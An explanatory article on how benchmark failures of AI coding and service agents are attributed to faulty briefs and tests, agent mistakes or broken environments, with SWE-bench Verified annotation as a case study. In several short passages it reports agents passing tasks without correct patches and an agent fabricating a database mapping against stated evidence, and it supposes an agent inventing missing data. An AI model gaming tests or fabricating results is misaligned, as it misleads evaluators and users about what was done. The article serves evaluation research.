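# Attributing AI agent task failures to specification error or execution error

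## How an agent task is set, run and graded

Failure attribution for AI agents means finding out why an agent did not complete a task. An agent is a language model that uses software tools to read files and run commands, and chooses each step after looking at the results of the last. A run may fail because of a specification error, where the instructions or the checks on the work were at fault, or an execution error, where the task was sound but the agent did it badly. A third possible cause is a fault in the machine the agent worked on. People investigating a failure usually start with very little information, often just the task's name and the word "failed".

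Much of the research concerns programming, because software projects come with tests that a computer can run, which makes each attempt easy to grade. The clearest example is SWE-bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to compare AI systems) that researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released in 2023. Some developers have since moved on. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company no longer reports scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that human annotators had screened. The format is still in use, and the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) covers benchmarks that apply it to other programming languages, problems that involve images, and new features.

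### The parts of a task

An agent task starts with something a person wants, such as fixing a bug in a program or moving a flight to another day. The *brief* is the text that conveys this goal to the agent. Papers on the subject also call it the prompt, issue text or problem statement. The *environment* is where the agent works. For coding tasks, this is usually a container, an isolated copy of a computer system that holds the project's code and the other software it needs.

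An agent is a model plus a *scaffold*, the software that passes the model's requests to the tools, returns the results and keeps the loop going. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that an agent benchmark score measures both together. The *trajectory* is the full record of a run, including its messages, tool calls and results. Anthropic distinguishes it from the *outcome*, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. An agent may end a run by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the database holds a reservation.

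The agent cannot see the remaining parts. The *hidden tests* grade its work. The *reference solution*, or gold patch, is one that people already consider correct. If it passes the tests, that proves that the task is solvable and that the grading software can accept at least one correct solution, but it is not evidence that the tests would accept a different one.

### How SWE-bench builds and grades a task

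*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. A GitHub user who finds a bug or wants a feature opens an *issue*, a ticket with a title and a description. A developer who has a solution submits a *pull request*, a set of changes to the code, which the project's maintainers discuss and merge if they are satisfied. A resolved issue and its pull request therefore contain a request, an accepted answer and sometimes tests for that answer.

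The team gathered 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept 11,407 candidates that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. A script then split each pull request by file path. Changes to files with a word such as "test" in the path became the hidden tests, and all other changes became the reference solution. The brief consists of the issue's title and description, plus any comments posted on the issue before the pull request's first commit (saved change). This cut-off keeps details of the solution out of the brief, but it also excludes decisions the maintainers made later, while reviewing the change, and the hidden tests include some of those decisions.

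Next the team ran the tests twice, first on the old code and then with the reference solution applied. Tests that failed the first time and passed the second went on the FAIL_TO_PASS list, and the team kept only tasks with at least one such test. Tests that passed both times went on the PASS_TO_PASS list, to catch repairs that break something else. The team also dropped candidates with installation or runtime errors, which left 2,294 tasks.

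To avoid unfair tests, the builders filtered out tasks whose tests call a function or class that first appears in the reference solution, because its name is arbitrary and even a human developer might have no way to guess it. The filter missed some cases. In the task pylint-4551, which OpenAI describes, the tests import a function named get_annotation. The brief never mentions that name, so many valid fixes fail on the import.

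An agent that takes on a SWE-bench task gets the brief and the code as it stood before the fix. Briefs average 195 words and codebases 438,000 lines, while the average reference solution touches about 33 lines. The agent's edits form a patch, a file that lists lines to add and remove. Grading then goes as follows:

1. The grading software restores the code to its state before the fix and installs it in a prepared environment.
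2. It applies the hidden tests, and after them the agent's patch.
3. It runs the tests and reads the status of each one from the log.
4. It marks the task as resolved only if every test on both lists has passed.

If a patch does not apply, the grader automatically tries once to fix its formatting. If the patch still does not apply, it scores zero. A test missing from the log counts as failed, so a crash in the test software can lower the agent's score as much as a wrong answer.

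The all-or-nothing rule gives the same headline score to patches that fail in different ways. In an appendix, Jimenez and colleagues sort the unresolved patches more finely: some do what the issue asks but break older behaviour, some do only part of what it asks, and others have no effect on any test or leave the code worse than before. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) treats even a pass as an operational outcome, not a complete measure of whether the agent resolved the issue.

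### The validity condition, and how it breaks

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repair of a later benchmark in the same format, defines a task as valid if every solution that satisfies the brief passes and every other solution fails. If B is the set of all solutions that satisfy the brief and T is the set that the tests accept, a task is valid when B = T. A *false failure* is correct work that fails (in B but not T), and a *false pass* is wrong or incomplete work that passes (in T but not B). A *task defect* is any fault in the brief, the tests or the environment that produces either of these grades.

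The condition is strict, and nobody can check it in full because both sets contain a huge number of possible patches. Dan and colleagues check two patches per task, confirming that the reference solution passes and an empty patch fails, which is a sensible minimum.

There is a further difficulty, which the notation in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) happens to bring out. It represents a SWE-bench-style task as an issue, a state of the code, a reference solution and a set of tests. None of the four is the thing that the requester wanted. The issue is an attempt to describe it and the reference solution is one way of supplying it, but the set of everything the requester would have been happy with (call it W) is written down nowhere. So there are three sets to compare, and a solution can fall inside or outside each of them:

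| Wanted (W) | Brief allows (B) | Tests accept (T) | What the grade amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | A correct pass |
| yes | yes | no | A false failure |
| no | yes | no | A false failure by the brief, although the requester would have turned the work down |
| yes | no | no | A correct failure by the brief, although the requester would have taken the work |
| yes | no | yes | A false pass by the brief, which the requester would not mind |
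| no | yes | yes | A correct pass by the brief, and a false one for the requester |
| no | no | yes | A false pass |
| no | no | no | A correct failure |

The task scikit-learn-14520, an example from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), contains two of these situations. In the issue, a user reports that a scikit-learn function ignores its "copy" parameter and asks whether they have missed something. One natural response is to make the parameter work, but the maintainers decided to phase it out. The hidden test checks that any use of the parameter triggers a deprecation warning with one exact message, including the version numbers. The maintainers settled on that wording in the pull request discussion, which the agent cannot read.

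Suppose one agent makes the parameter work. The brief allows this, but the maintainers evidently did not want it, and the test rejects it. Another agent guesses that the parameter should be removed and writes a warning in its own words. The maintainers could hardly object to anything but the phrasing, yet the test rejects this too. Both are false failures if the standard is the brief, but only the second is if the standard is the maintainers' intention. The benchmarks use the brief as the standard, which seems right for judging an agent that has no other information about what is wanted. As a result, "correct work" has a narrower sense in this literature than it would have for a customer.

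Anthropic describes a case from outside coding in which a model failed the evaluation as written but served the user better than the expected answer would have. Claude Opus 4.5 was working on a flight-booking problem in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and found a loophole in the airline's policy. Whether the brief allowed the move depends on how one reads the policy.

OpenAI's July 2026 audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, explains why tests from pull requests are prone to these mismatches. Developers wrote them to validate one specific change, for colleagues who had followed the discussion, and not to define a standard that any sound implementation could meet. Tests written this way can also be too lax, because a developer who knows what the new code does may leave part of it unchecked, and an incomplete fix then passes. *Establishing Best Practices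 for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct patch.

Zhu and colleagues also show that B = T is not quite enough. They split validity into two equivalences. *Outcome validity* holds if success at the task is equivalent to a positive result from the grader, which is close to the condition above. *Task validity* holds if success is equivalent to having the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. Their example is τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Some of its requests are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the right response is to refuse. An agent that returns nothing also leaves the booking unchanged, so it passes. Such an agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, more than an agent that used GPT-4o. Those grades are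 defensible as statements about the booking, but they don't show whether the agent understands the ticketing rules.

### Why "failed" leaves the cause open

Jimenez and colleagues work through another task, sphinx-8713, by hand. The issue says that Sphinx, a documentation generator, formats one heading wrongly when a certain setting is on. SWE-Llama, a model the team had trained, found the right function but changed it to behave as though the setting were always on. The patch failed a hidden test that ran with the setting off. The brief had named the setting, so the fault was the model's. This failure is scored the same as one on scikit-learn-14520, and a person had to read the brief, the patch and the tests side by side to tell them apart.

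The scaffold is another possible cause. In 2024 OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a better one. The gap has probably narrowed for strong models. In 2026 Dan and colleagues ran three models under three scaffolds each. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 percentage points for one model, 1.7 for another and 7.5 for the third.

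The same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. In that experiment, the task accounted for 32% of the variance in pass or fail, the model for 2.7%, the scaffold for 0.3%, and variation between runs for about 65%. A single failure is therefore weak evidence about the task, the model or the scaffold. Repeated failure is stronger evidence, and Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the most likely explanation is a broken task. Such a result is a reason to inspect the task, but it doesn't prove the task is broken, because a model could also fail every attempt at a fair but very hard task.

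Whether the task or the agent is at fault matters most directly for estimates of capability. False failures lower a score and false passes raise it, and the two can partly cancel in a total, which hides both. Zhu and colleagues put the resulting errors at up to 100% of the score in relative terms. Defective tasks also account for a larger share of failures as agents improve. In an invented benchmark of 100 tasks, ten have tests that no correct solution can pass. An agent that solves 45 of the 90 sound tasks has 55 failures, and the defective tasks account for under a fifth of them (the agent would have failed some of those ten on a fair test anyway). An agent that solves 85 of the 90 has 15 failures, and the same ten tasks account for two thirds of them.

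Safety decisions depend on these estimates. In 2024 OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several measures of model autonomy under its Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for tracking dangerous capabilities. It concluded that the benchmark was underestimating its models. Underestimates are more worrying than overestimates here, because a model could cross a risk threshold while its score stays below it. In its 2026 audit, OpenAI added that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases (the arguments that a system is safe enough to release) and distort research priorities.

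For an engineer, the practical question is whether to change the model or the task. Training a model to pass the scikit-learn test would mean training it to guess the wording of a message it has never seen. Dismissing the sphinx failure because "the benchmark is noisy" would leave a real weakness uncorrected. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review that draws on 164 scholarly works, Jarmak (2026) finds that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system and warns that a higher score can come from an easier test. Anyone who loosens a test after a failure therefore has to show that the old test was wrong, because loosening it tends to raise the score either way.

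## What counts as a specification error and what as an execution error

Two failures can look the same in a test log but have different causes. Anthropic reports from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, that an agent told to write a script, but not where to save it, can fail because the tests look for the file at one particular path. This is a specification error, since the brief left out the path. *RoadmapBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents upgrade a software project to a later version, includes a run in which the model Qwen3.6-Plus wrote a class called ASGIConductor but did not make it available from the module falcon.testing, so the tests could not find it. This is an execution error, because the brief had named that module.

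### The three classes

A *specification error* is a failure caused by the brief, the tests or a mismatch between them. An *execution error* is a failure caused by the agent's work on a task with an adequate brief and fair tests. An *environment fault* is a failure caused by the container, the dependencies or the grading software, regardless of what the agent did.

All three terms describe the cause of one failed run, whereas a task defect is a property of the task, whether or not it affected a given run. For example, if a task has an unfair test but the agent stops before it writes any code, the failure is an execution error even though the task is defective.

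The sets from the previous section identify some specification errors but not all. If the agent's work is in B (the brief allows it) but not in T (the tests reject it), the failure is a specification error. But when a brief contradicts itself, no solution can satisfy it, so B is empty and anything the agent submits falls outside B, even though the failure comes from the brief. To cover such cases, auditors need to ask what a worker could have been expected to do.

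*RoadmapBench* uses two classes instead of three. The task class covers gaps in the instructions, brittle tests, missing dependencies, and grading errors such as wrong weights. The model class covers design failures, bugs, and errors that the agent noticed but could not fix in time. Two classes are enough for correcting a score, since nothing in the task class should count against the agent. Environment faults are still worth separating because they can be repaired without working out what the requester meant, for example by installing a missing package.

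### The competent-worker test

Auditors usually ask whether a competent worker, with only what the agent could see, would have produced work that the tests accept. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, written for the developers who screened that benchmark, split this question in two. Annotators first imagined they were experienced engineers who had the full codebase and the issue text but could not ask for clarification, and judged whether the issue was specified well enough for a meaningful attempt. They then studied the reference solution and the hidden tests, and judged whether all reasonable solutions should pass.

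A task can be very hard and still be fair, since competence here doesn't mean speed. A separate question covered how long the fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code, and the longest option was more than four hours. In *Good Benchmarks*, a guide based on work for Terminal-Bench, Bercovich (2026) similarly argues that a task should be hard because of the problem itself, not because its author withheld a fact.

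The phrase "a competent worker" could mean some competent workers or all of them. Suppose a brief has two sensible readings, the tests accept only one, and half of all good engineers would pick that one. Some competent workers would pass, but an agent that chose the other reading has done nothing wrong. Attribution therefore needs the stricter standard, in which every reasonable solution passes. Taken literally, that standard would fault nearly every test suite, because someone can always think of an odd but valid solution. OpenAI's instructions allowed for this by including a separate answer for tests that reject only unusual solutions.

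Applying "only what the agent could see" requires checking what the scaffold passed to the agent. OpenAI later told its annotators to assume that images embedded in an issue would be visible. If the scaffold passes on only the text, an agent working on an issue with a screenshot has less information than the imagined engineer.

Two other versions of the test use a pair of experts. Anthropic calls a task good if two domain experts would independently agree on whether an attempt passes. In Bercovich's version, each expert reads the brief and writes a grading program, and any work that passes one program should pass the other. Disagreement between the experts is good evidence that the brief is ambiguous, but agreement is weaker evidence that the task is sound, because both experts can still disagree with the hidden tests.

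If a competent worker would also have failed, the failure was at least partly caused by the task. If the worker would have passed and the environment was working properly, the failure is an execution error.

### One brief, seven outcomes

Suppose a requester writes "Export the customers as a sorted CSV file" to an agent working in the code of a company's customer database. (CSV is a plain-text table format with commas between the columns.) In some of the cases below, the requester adds "by surname".

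| Case | Brief | What the agent did | What went wrong | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | "sorted" | Sorted by surname | The tests require newest customers first, which nothing visible to the agent mentions | Specification error |
| Requirement inferable from nearby code | "sorted" | Sorted by surname | The tests require customer-number order, which all nine existing exports use | Execution error, if the agent should have followed the convention |
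| Clear brief disobeyed | "sorted by surname" | Left the rows in database order | The tests check for surname order | Execution error |
| Brief carried out, wish not met | "sorted by surname" | Sorted by surname | The tests pass, but the requester needed to see who owed the most money | Specification error |
| Strict test, sound brief | "sorted by surname" | Sorted by surname, with quotation marks only where a field needs them | The test compares the file, byte for byte, with one that puts every field in quotation marks | Specification error |
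| Broken environment | "sorted by surname" | Wrote a correct export script | The database in the container never started | Environment fault |
| Flawed brief and flawed work | "sorted" | Sorted by surname and dropped every customer without an email address | The tests require newest first, and they require every customer | Both |

Even when an agent seems to have disobeyed a clear brief, classifying the failure depends on what the requester had told it by then. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), which studies agents that receive feedback between attempts, has a label for mistakes in which the agent leaves out behaviour "already expressed to the agent". If the requester first mentions a requirement in feedback, leaving it out can count as this mistake in the next attempt, but not in the first.

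An agent can still be at fault for what it does in a broken environment. In *Buildrix* (2026), a benchmark of building-engineering tasks, one agent's sandbox had no network access, so it could not reach the weather service that a task required. If an agent in that position reports the problem, the failure is purely an environment fault. If it makes up the weather data, or the customers in the invented case, the agent is also at fault, even though honest work would have failed too. However, if the brief is "get the database running again", the dead database is part of the task, not an environment fault.

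### Verification, validation and the test oracle

If an agent sorts a list by surname as instructed, but the requester needed to know who owed the most, the test log shows no failure. In *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984), Barry Boehm described *verification* as asking "Am I building the product right?" and *validation* as asking "Am I building the right product?" An execution error is a failure of verification, since the work doesn't match the specification. The surname list passes verification but fails validation, because the instruction didn't ask for what the requester needed.

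Bercovich observes that a task with a full page of precise requirements can be "perfectly well specified and still wrong", because a language model has usually written the requirements and nobody has checked the details.

Boehm's distinction is harder to apply to agent benchmarks because they have two specifications, the brief and the tests. An agent sees only the brief, so it can meet the brief and still fail verification against the tests.

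A *test oracle* is whatever testers use to decide whether an output is correct. Elaine Weyuker pointed out in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982) that for some programs no oracle exists, or using one would take too much work. For example, a program may be written because nobody knows the answer it is meant to compute. In a benchmark, the hidden tests act as the oracle, and the people who wrote them can be wrong.

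*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) gives an example from electrical engineering. Indicators along a power line register a fault current only if the fault lies further down the line. The grading code was off by one position, so it predicted a signal from an indicator that would not have given one. The benchmark's reference solver used the same function as the grader, so their results matched and the self-check passed. The mistake became apparent only when three agents applied the correct physics and their answers didn't match the grader's.

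By the competent-worker test, this is a specification error, since a good engineer would have failed too. But an auditor who only checked that the reference solution passed would have approved the task. Agreement between agents can reveal such errors but doesn't prove them, because several models may misread the task in the same way. Bercovich considers it usually suspicious, but sometimes harmless, when several agents reach the same wrong answer.

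### Whether the brief or the test is at fault

If the tests require newest-first order but the brief specifies only "sorted", the task's author can remove the mismatch either by adding "newest first" to the brief or by changing the test to accept any sensible order. An auditor who calls the original task a "bad brief" or a "bad test" is often just indicating which of the two they would rewrite.

The label a task gets may mean little. The hidden test for the task scikit-learn-14520 requires one exact warning message, and OpenAI's annotation instructions use the task as the example both of a vague issue and of tests that are too narrow, too broad or aimed at something else. Both descriptions are fair. The reviewers in OpenAI's 2026 audit also tended to give a task several labels, while OpenAI's agent-assisted review gave fewer.

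The ease of a repair can also influence the label. Bercovich writes that if a brief allows several reasonable approaches, either the grader must accept them all or the brief must be made more specific, and that changing the brief is usually simpler. An auditor who chooses the label by the easiest repair will therefore find more faulty briefs than one who starts from the test code. This makes it hard to compare counts of faulty briefs and faulty graders across audits.

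A reasonable way to separate an unstated requirement from an overly strict test (a "narrow test" in OpenAI's older terms) is to ask what the requester wanted. If the requester needed the newest customers first, the brief left out something important, but if any order would have done, the test is too strict. This approach works well for the quotation marks in the CSV file, which no requester is likely to care about. It works less well for the exact text of a warning, which may be an accident of one developer's phrasing or something that other programs search for. The task files also don't record what the requester wanted (the set W).

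The failure is a specification error under either label, because the agent could not have known about the order. Whether the fault is in the brief or the test matters to whoever has to repair the task, and to anyone comparing how often each goes wrong.

### What a worker could reasonably infer

Fault is harder to assign when the brief omits a requirement that is visible elsewhere. In the CSV example, all nine existing exports list customers by number. Anyone can check that, but whether a tenth export should do the same depends on a norm, and auditors apply different ones.

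OpenAI calls a prompt underspecified if it omits requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that are "not reasonably inferable". The audit gave its investigator agents access to the code because nearby files and a project's conventions often settle what a brief leaves open. *RoadmapBench* defines an instruction gap as a behavioural requirement that the instruction doesn't mention. Read literally, this definition makes the customer-number case a specification error, while OpenAI's makes it an execution error. Both definitions are defensible, depending on what a benchmark is meant to measure. A test of software engineering should include reading the surrounding code, since that is part of a developer's job. In a test of how well agents carry out explicit instructions, a hidden convention only adds noise.

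Even under the more demanding norm, a careful worker could use the same nine files to argue for either answer. If every export in the project is already in customer-number order, the requester had no need to ask for a sorted file, so the word "sorted" could be a hint that this export should be different.

An experiment could provide useful evidence, but it couldn't replace the norm. Suppose ten engineers are given the brief and we count how many follow the convention. If all ten do, an agent that doesn't follow it has little excuse. If six do, somebody still has to decide whether six is enough, and whether the ten should have been specialists or generalists.

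In the disagreements Bercovich describes, a reviewer calls a task underspecified and its author answers that the missing detail is standard in the field. Bercovich's remedy is to require an authoritative source for that claim. The argument then rests on documents rather than opinion, although this can't help with conventions that nobody has written down. The opposite mistake is to treat every assumption as a gap in the specification. Bercovich recalls a language model that judged an instruction insufficient because a test assumed that a person was shorter than three metres.

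People can still apply the broad division fairly consistently. For *RoadmapBench*, two annotators independently sorted 40 trajectories into task-side and model-side failures. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.83, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They shared a rubric and worked examples, so the figure partly measures how well the rubric set a common standard, and it doesn't measure whether that standard was right.

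Some labels also imply that the agent was at fault. *RoadmapBench* attributes 5.9% of the 3,603 failed subtasks it analyzed to misunderstanding, meaning that the agent misread the specification, and counts these as implementation errors by the agent. But unclear text can also cause a misunderstanding, so the label fits only if the specification was clear enough to understand. The benchmark's builders had looked for faulty instructions and repaired them, so assuming that the instructions were clear is more reasonable here than it would be for unchecked tasks.

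### When either fault would have been enough

In the case with two faults, the tests require an order that nobody stated, and the agent dropped some customers. Let S be 1 if the tests require the unstated order, E be 1 if the agent dropped customers, and F be 1 if the run fails. Then F = S or E.

The ordinary way to test for a cause is to ask whether the outcome would have happened without it, which lawyers call the *but-for* test. If a run contains a specification error and an execution error, and either alone would make it fail, then removing just one of them would not prevent the failure. Neither error is therefore a but-for cause, even though nothing else went wrong. An agent developer could use this argument to clear the agent, and a benchmark author could use it to clear the task.

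Philosophers call this situation *overdetermination*, as when two fires reach a house together and either alone would have burnt it down. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations* (2005), allow the but-for question to be asked under changed circumstances. They represent each event as a variable, with equations for how the variables depend on one another. A fault counts as a cause if the outcome would depend on it with certain other variables set to suitable values, subject to conditions that exclude factors that played no part. Both faults are causes here because F depends on S when E is set to 0, and on E when S is set to 0.

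Halpern revised the definition in 2015 so that other variables may be held fixed only at their actual values. Under this version, S and E together are a cause, and each is part of that cause but not a cause alone. Hana Chockler and Halpern had earlier proposed a degree of responsibility of 1/(k+1), where k is the number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on a given fault. Here k is 1, so each fault has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Under all of these versions, both faults contribute to the failure.

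Cases of what philosophers call *preemption* can look like overdetermination. In *RoadmapBench*, GPT-5.4 wrote one faulty import statement that made a whole project impossible to load, so the test software could not collect any tests and all five subtasks failed. Suppose, hypothetically, that one of those tests was unfair and would have rejected correct work. The but-for test again does not identify the import error as a cause, because the run would have failed the unfair test without it. Halpern and Pearl's method lets us hold fixed the fact that the unfair test never ran. If we then correct the import, the run no longer fails. The import error is therefore the cause, and the unfair test is a defect that had no effect on this run.

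Jarmak suggests a practical check that gives the same answer. The investigator imagines that a step had been correct, with everything before it unchanged, and asks whether the later failure could still have happened "through the observed path". A step that caused the failure still counts as its cause even if the task could also have failed through some other path.

Investigators can often separate the two faults by looking at individual tests. If one test checks the order of the customers and another checks that they are all there, the first fails because of S and the second because of E. The but-for test works for each failure, since the overdetermination came from the rule that combines all the tests into one grade. If a single test compares the whole file with a reference copy, its result can't separate the faults, and the investigator has to examine the output directly.

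Some studies need one label per run. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), in which agents use a robot arm to carry out laboratory experiments, chooses the earlier of two causes if that cause alone would have been enough to make the run fail. This rule is a sensible way to choose between an agent's own mistakes, but it would be badly biased towards blaming the brief if it were used to choose between the brief and the agent, because the brief always comes first. The review in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* also gives each failure a primary label for the earliest mistake that the evidence supports, but it adds secondary labels for further problems.

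Giving each failed run a single label can hide other errors in that run. In *Buildrix*, where an AI grader named one main cause per failed run, failures from unclear requirements fell from 101 to 0 once the agents received a structured request, and execution mistakes rose from 0 to 9. Some of those mistakes may have been present before but gone uncounted because the grader named the unclear request as the main cause, and others may have become possible only when the agents got further into the work, but the counts can't distinguish these cases.

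### The agent that could have asked

So far the agent has had to choose an order for the customers without help. Many real agents can message the requester, which changes what we can fairly expect of them.

The case for blaming the agent is that a good employee would ask about a gap in the instructions. Asking "Sorted by what?" takes a few seconds, while a wrong guess may waste an hour or give somebody a misleading file. The agent also encounters the gap while doing the task, whereas the requester may not realise there is one. The case is strongest when the agent had evidence of the problem and carried on. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to ask for help, describes a database task in which the supplied information stated that a column called economic_resilience did not exist. GPT-5.4 matched the phrase "stable economic conditions" to that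 column anyway and ran its query. The benchmark classes this as fabrication, separate from reasoning mistakes.

The argument for blaming the requester is that only the requester knows what was wanted. Writing it down was the requester's job, and an agent that asks about every open detail returns that work to the requester. An agent also can't ask about an ambiguity it hasn't noticed. If it reads "sorted" as "sorted by surname" without noticing another meaning, it has no reason to ask. Hindsight can make the agent seem at fault, because after any failure one can think of a question that would have prevented it. Jarmak warns against inferring obligations from hindsight. An investigator should take them from the contracts in force during the run, and a component that nobody assigned to check something isn't responsible merely because it could have caught the error.

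*Clarify Before Executing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that produces three-dimensional models from requests that may be ambiguous, incomplete or mistaken. The agent learns to maximise V − λK, where V is a completion score from 0 to 1, K is the number of turns in the conversation, and λ is the penalty for each turn, including those spent asking questions. If the agent has chosen the right kind of task, V is the average accuracy of the settings the task needs.

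The same formula applies to the CSV file. Say the task has four settings, the agent is sure of three, and its best guess at the sort order has a 60% chance of being right. A wrong order reduces the score by a quarter, so guessing loses 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 on average. A question that settles the order in one extra turn is worth asking if λ is less than 0.1. The formula therefore implies that the agent ought to ask when the doubt is large, the detail matters and the requester can easily spare the time, which seems about right. It makes the duty to ask precise but doesn't show how demanding that duty should be, because the designer chooses λ and the score treats a wrong sort order the same whether the file is a draft or the basis for a thousand invoices.

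A fair rule would count an agent's failure to ask about a gap in the brief as an execution error if the agent had a working way to ask, its instructions allowed questions, and the gap was visible in the material it had. The flawed brief would still be a contributing cause, as in the cases with two faults. If any of the three conditions is missing, or if the agent asks and gets a wrong answer, the requester remains responsible. In the many benchmarks where another language model plays the requester, a wrong answer is a fault in the test setup.

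SWE-bench allows no questions. Under OpenAI's instructions, which are explicit on this point, the imagined engineer has to work from the issue and the code alone. An agent can only pick a sensible reading and perhaps note the assumption. If the hidden tests require another reading, the failure is a specification error. In an office where the requester was available, the same work on the same brief could be an execution error, because the agent could have asked. Attribution therefore depends on the rules of the setting as well as on the brief, the tests and the work.

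### Longer lists of causes

Three classes are enough to decide whether a failure should count against the agent. An engineer who has to prevent the next failure also needs to know which component to repair, and several authors offer more detailed lists of failure types.

*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes nine causes of failure in agents that act on somebody's behalf, such as travel agents. Jarmak lists thirteen boundaries between components where a coding failure may enter. The table sorts both lists into the three classes, but the fit is approximate because neither work was designed around those classes.

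| Class | Wang and colleagues | Jarmak |
|---|---|---|
| Specification error | World model (the test world omits a real rule); evaluator | Admission and intent (the system accepted the wrong work or constraints); verifier adequacy |
| Execution error | Agent | Task decomposition; worker reasoning |
| Environment fault | Environment; substrate (the software, simulation or hardware that stands in for the world) | Execution environment; verifier execution; capacity and scheduling |
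| Depends on the case | Authority; contract; governance; human proxy (a simulated person) | Coordination and ownership; retrieval and freshness of information; external effects; aggregation; publication; recovery |

The last row shows where the three classes are too coarse. In one of Jarmak's examples, a planning agent chooses an obsolete interface, and a coding agent implements it faithfully. The planner seems responsible, though the fault may lie in the index it searched if that index supplied outdated documentation. The same outdated page could therefore cause an execution error if the index belongs to the scaffold, which is part of the agent, or an environment fault if the index came with the task.

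The constructed travel examples in Wang and colleagues show how one symptom can have different causes. In one, an agent proposes a ticket that costs more than its client authorised, and the system correctly blocks it. This is mainly a failure of the agent and its handling of authority. If the test world had left out a valid accessibility rule, the failure might instead belong to the world model. The nine causes can overlap, so a reviewer may name a primary cause and contributing ones. Jarmak also treats the thirteen boundaries as a vocabulary and advises keeping a chain of causes intact instead of forcing it into one category.

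Jarmak recommends ruling out the grader and the environment before blaming an agent, since a broken dependency or an unstable test can make correct work look wrong. One way to do this is to rerun the same work with a controlled change to the environment and see whether it still fails.

Sometimes the evidence doesn't establish what caused a failure. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, two record systems disagree about whether a shipment took place. Wang and colleagues would leave the case contested instead of forcing a verdict on the agent. Jarmak would mark such a case "unresolved" and note which missing observation would have settled it. If a customer export came out empty, for example, the missing observation might be when the database started. The environment was at fault if the database started after the agent's script ran, but the script was at fault if the database was already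 running.

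## How human annotators screened tasks for SWE-bench Verified

In 2024 OpenAI recruited 93 software developers to apply the competent-worker test to SWE-bench tasks, so that it could remove those that failed. That August, working with the benchmark's creators, it published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks intended to replace the original. OpenAI also released the annotators' individual labels, which other researchers have since used to check how often the annotators agreed and whether a language model could label the tasks instead.

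Before the annotation campaign, OpenAI had found that some tests were too specific, some issues were too vague and some environments were hard to set up reliably. The annotators checked the tests and the issues. To address the setup problem, OpenAI and the benchmark's creators wrote new grading software that runs each task in a container.

### The annotators' instructions

OpenAI drew 1,699 tasks at random from the 2,294 in SWE-bench. The annotators all had experience with Python. They didn't need to know SWE-bench's twelve projects beforehand, but OpenAI gave them time to study each one. OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks very carefully and used them to build onboarding tests that every annotator had to pass. Three annotators then labelled each task separately, for 5,097 reviews in all.

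An annotator began by opening the pull request that had resolved the issue and looking over the change and the code around it. The next step was to read the issue text, without following external links or reading the discussion below it, and rate the brief. The annotator then turned to the reference solution and the hidden tests, and rated the tests. OpenAI gave the annotators the same scale of severity, from 0 to 3, for both ratings:

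| Severity | The brief | The hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a successful solution requires | They cover all possible solutions |
| 1 | Some details are missing, but there is a sensible interpretation | They accept most correct solutions but may reject unusual ones |
| 2 | It is vague, and it is unclear what success would look like | They may reject some perfectly reasonable solutions |
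| 3 | It is almost impossible to understand without more information | They are too narrow or too broad, or look for something different from the issue |

Annotators had to explain each of these ratings in at least 100 characters. They also estimated how long the fix would take, reported any other major problem, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

Some issues probably looked clearer to annotators than they were, because annotators saw the accepted fix first. The fix may then have seemed obvious even when the issue was vague, while an agent has only the issue and the old code. The instructions told annotators to imagine working without the fix, but that is hard to do after seeing it.

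The form was also much better at catching false failures than false passes. The question about tests appeared under the heading "False Negatives", OpenAI's term for correct work that fails. Severity 3 does include tests that are too broad, but a reader can't tell from the number alone whether a test would reject good work or accept bad work. An annotator who noticed that an agent could easily cheat the tests had to report it under other major problems.

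### A good task and a bad one

OpenAI's example of a good task comes from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. The issue reports that the function kernS crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)" and includes the error message. The hidden test gives the function the same input and checks that it returns the right expression. OpenAI's published annotation rates both the brief and the tests at 0.

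The task scikit-learn-14520, whose hidden test requires an exact deprecation warning, does badly on both questions. OpenAI uses it as an example of severity 2 for briefs. The issue leaves unclear whether the ignored "copy" parameter is a bug or intentional. It also relies on links to the relevant lines of code, but this is not a serious problem because an engineer could find them in the codebase.

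The same task is an example of severity 3 for tests, because the issue mentions neither a warning nor a version number. OpenAI considers the task nearly impossible for an agent to solve, and either rating alone would have excluded it.

### The highest of three severities

For each question, OpenAI took the highest of the three annotators' severity ratings and discarded the task if it was 2 or more, so one annotator could remove a task that the other two considered sound. OpenAI chose this rule because an annotator can easily miss a problem, and it accepted that it would lose some good tasks. It also discarded tasks with other major problems.

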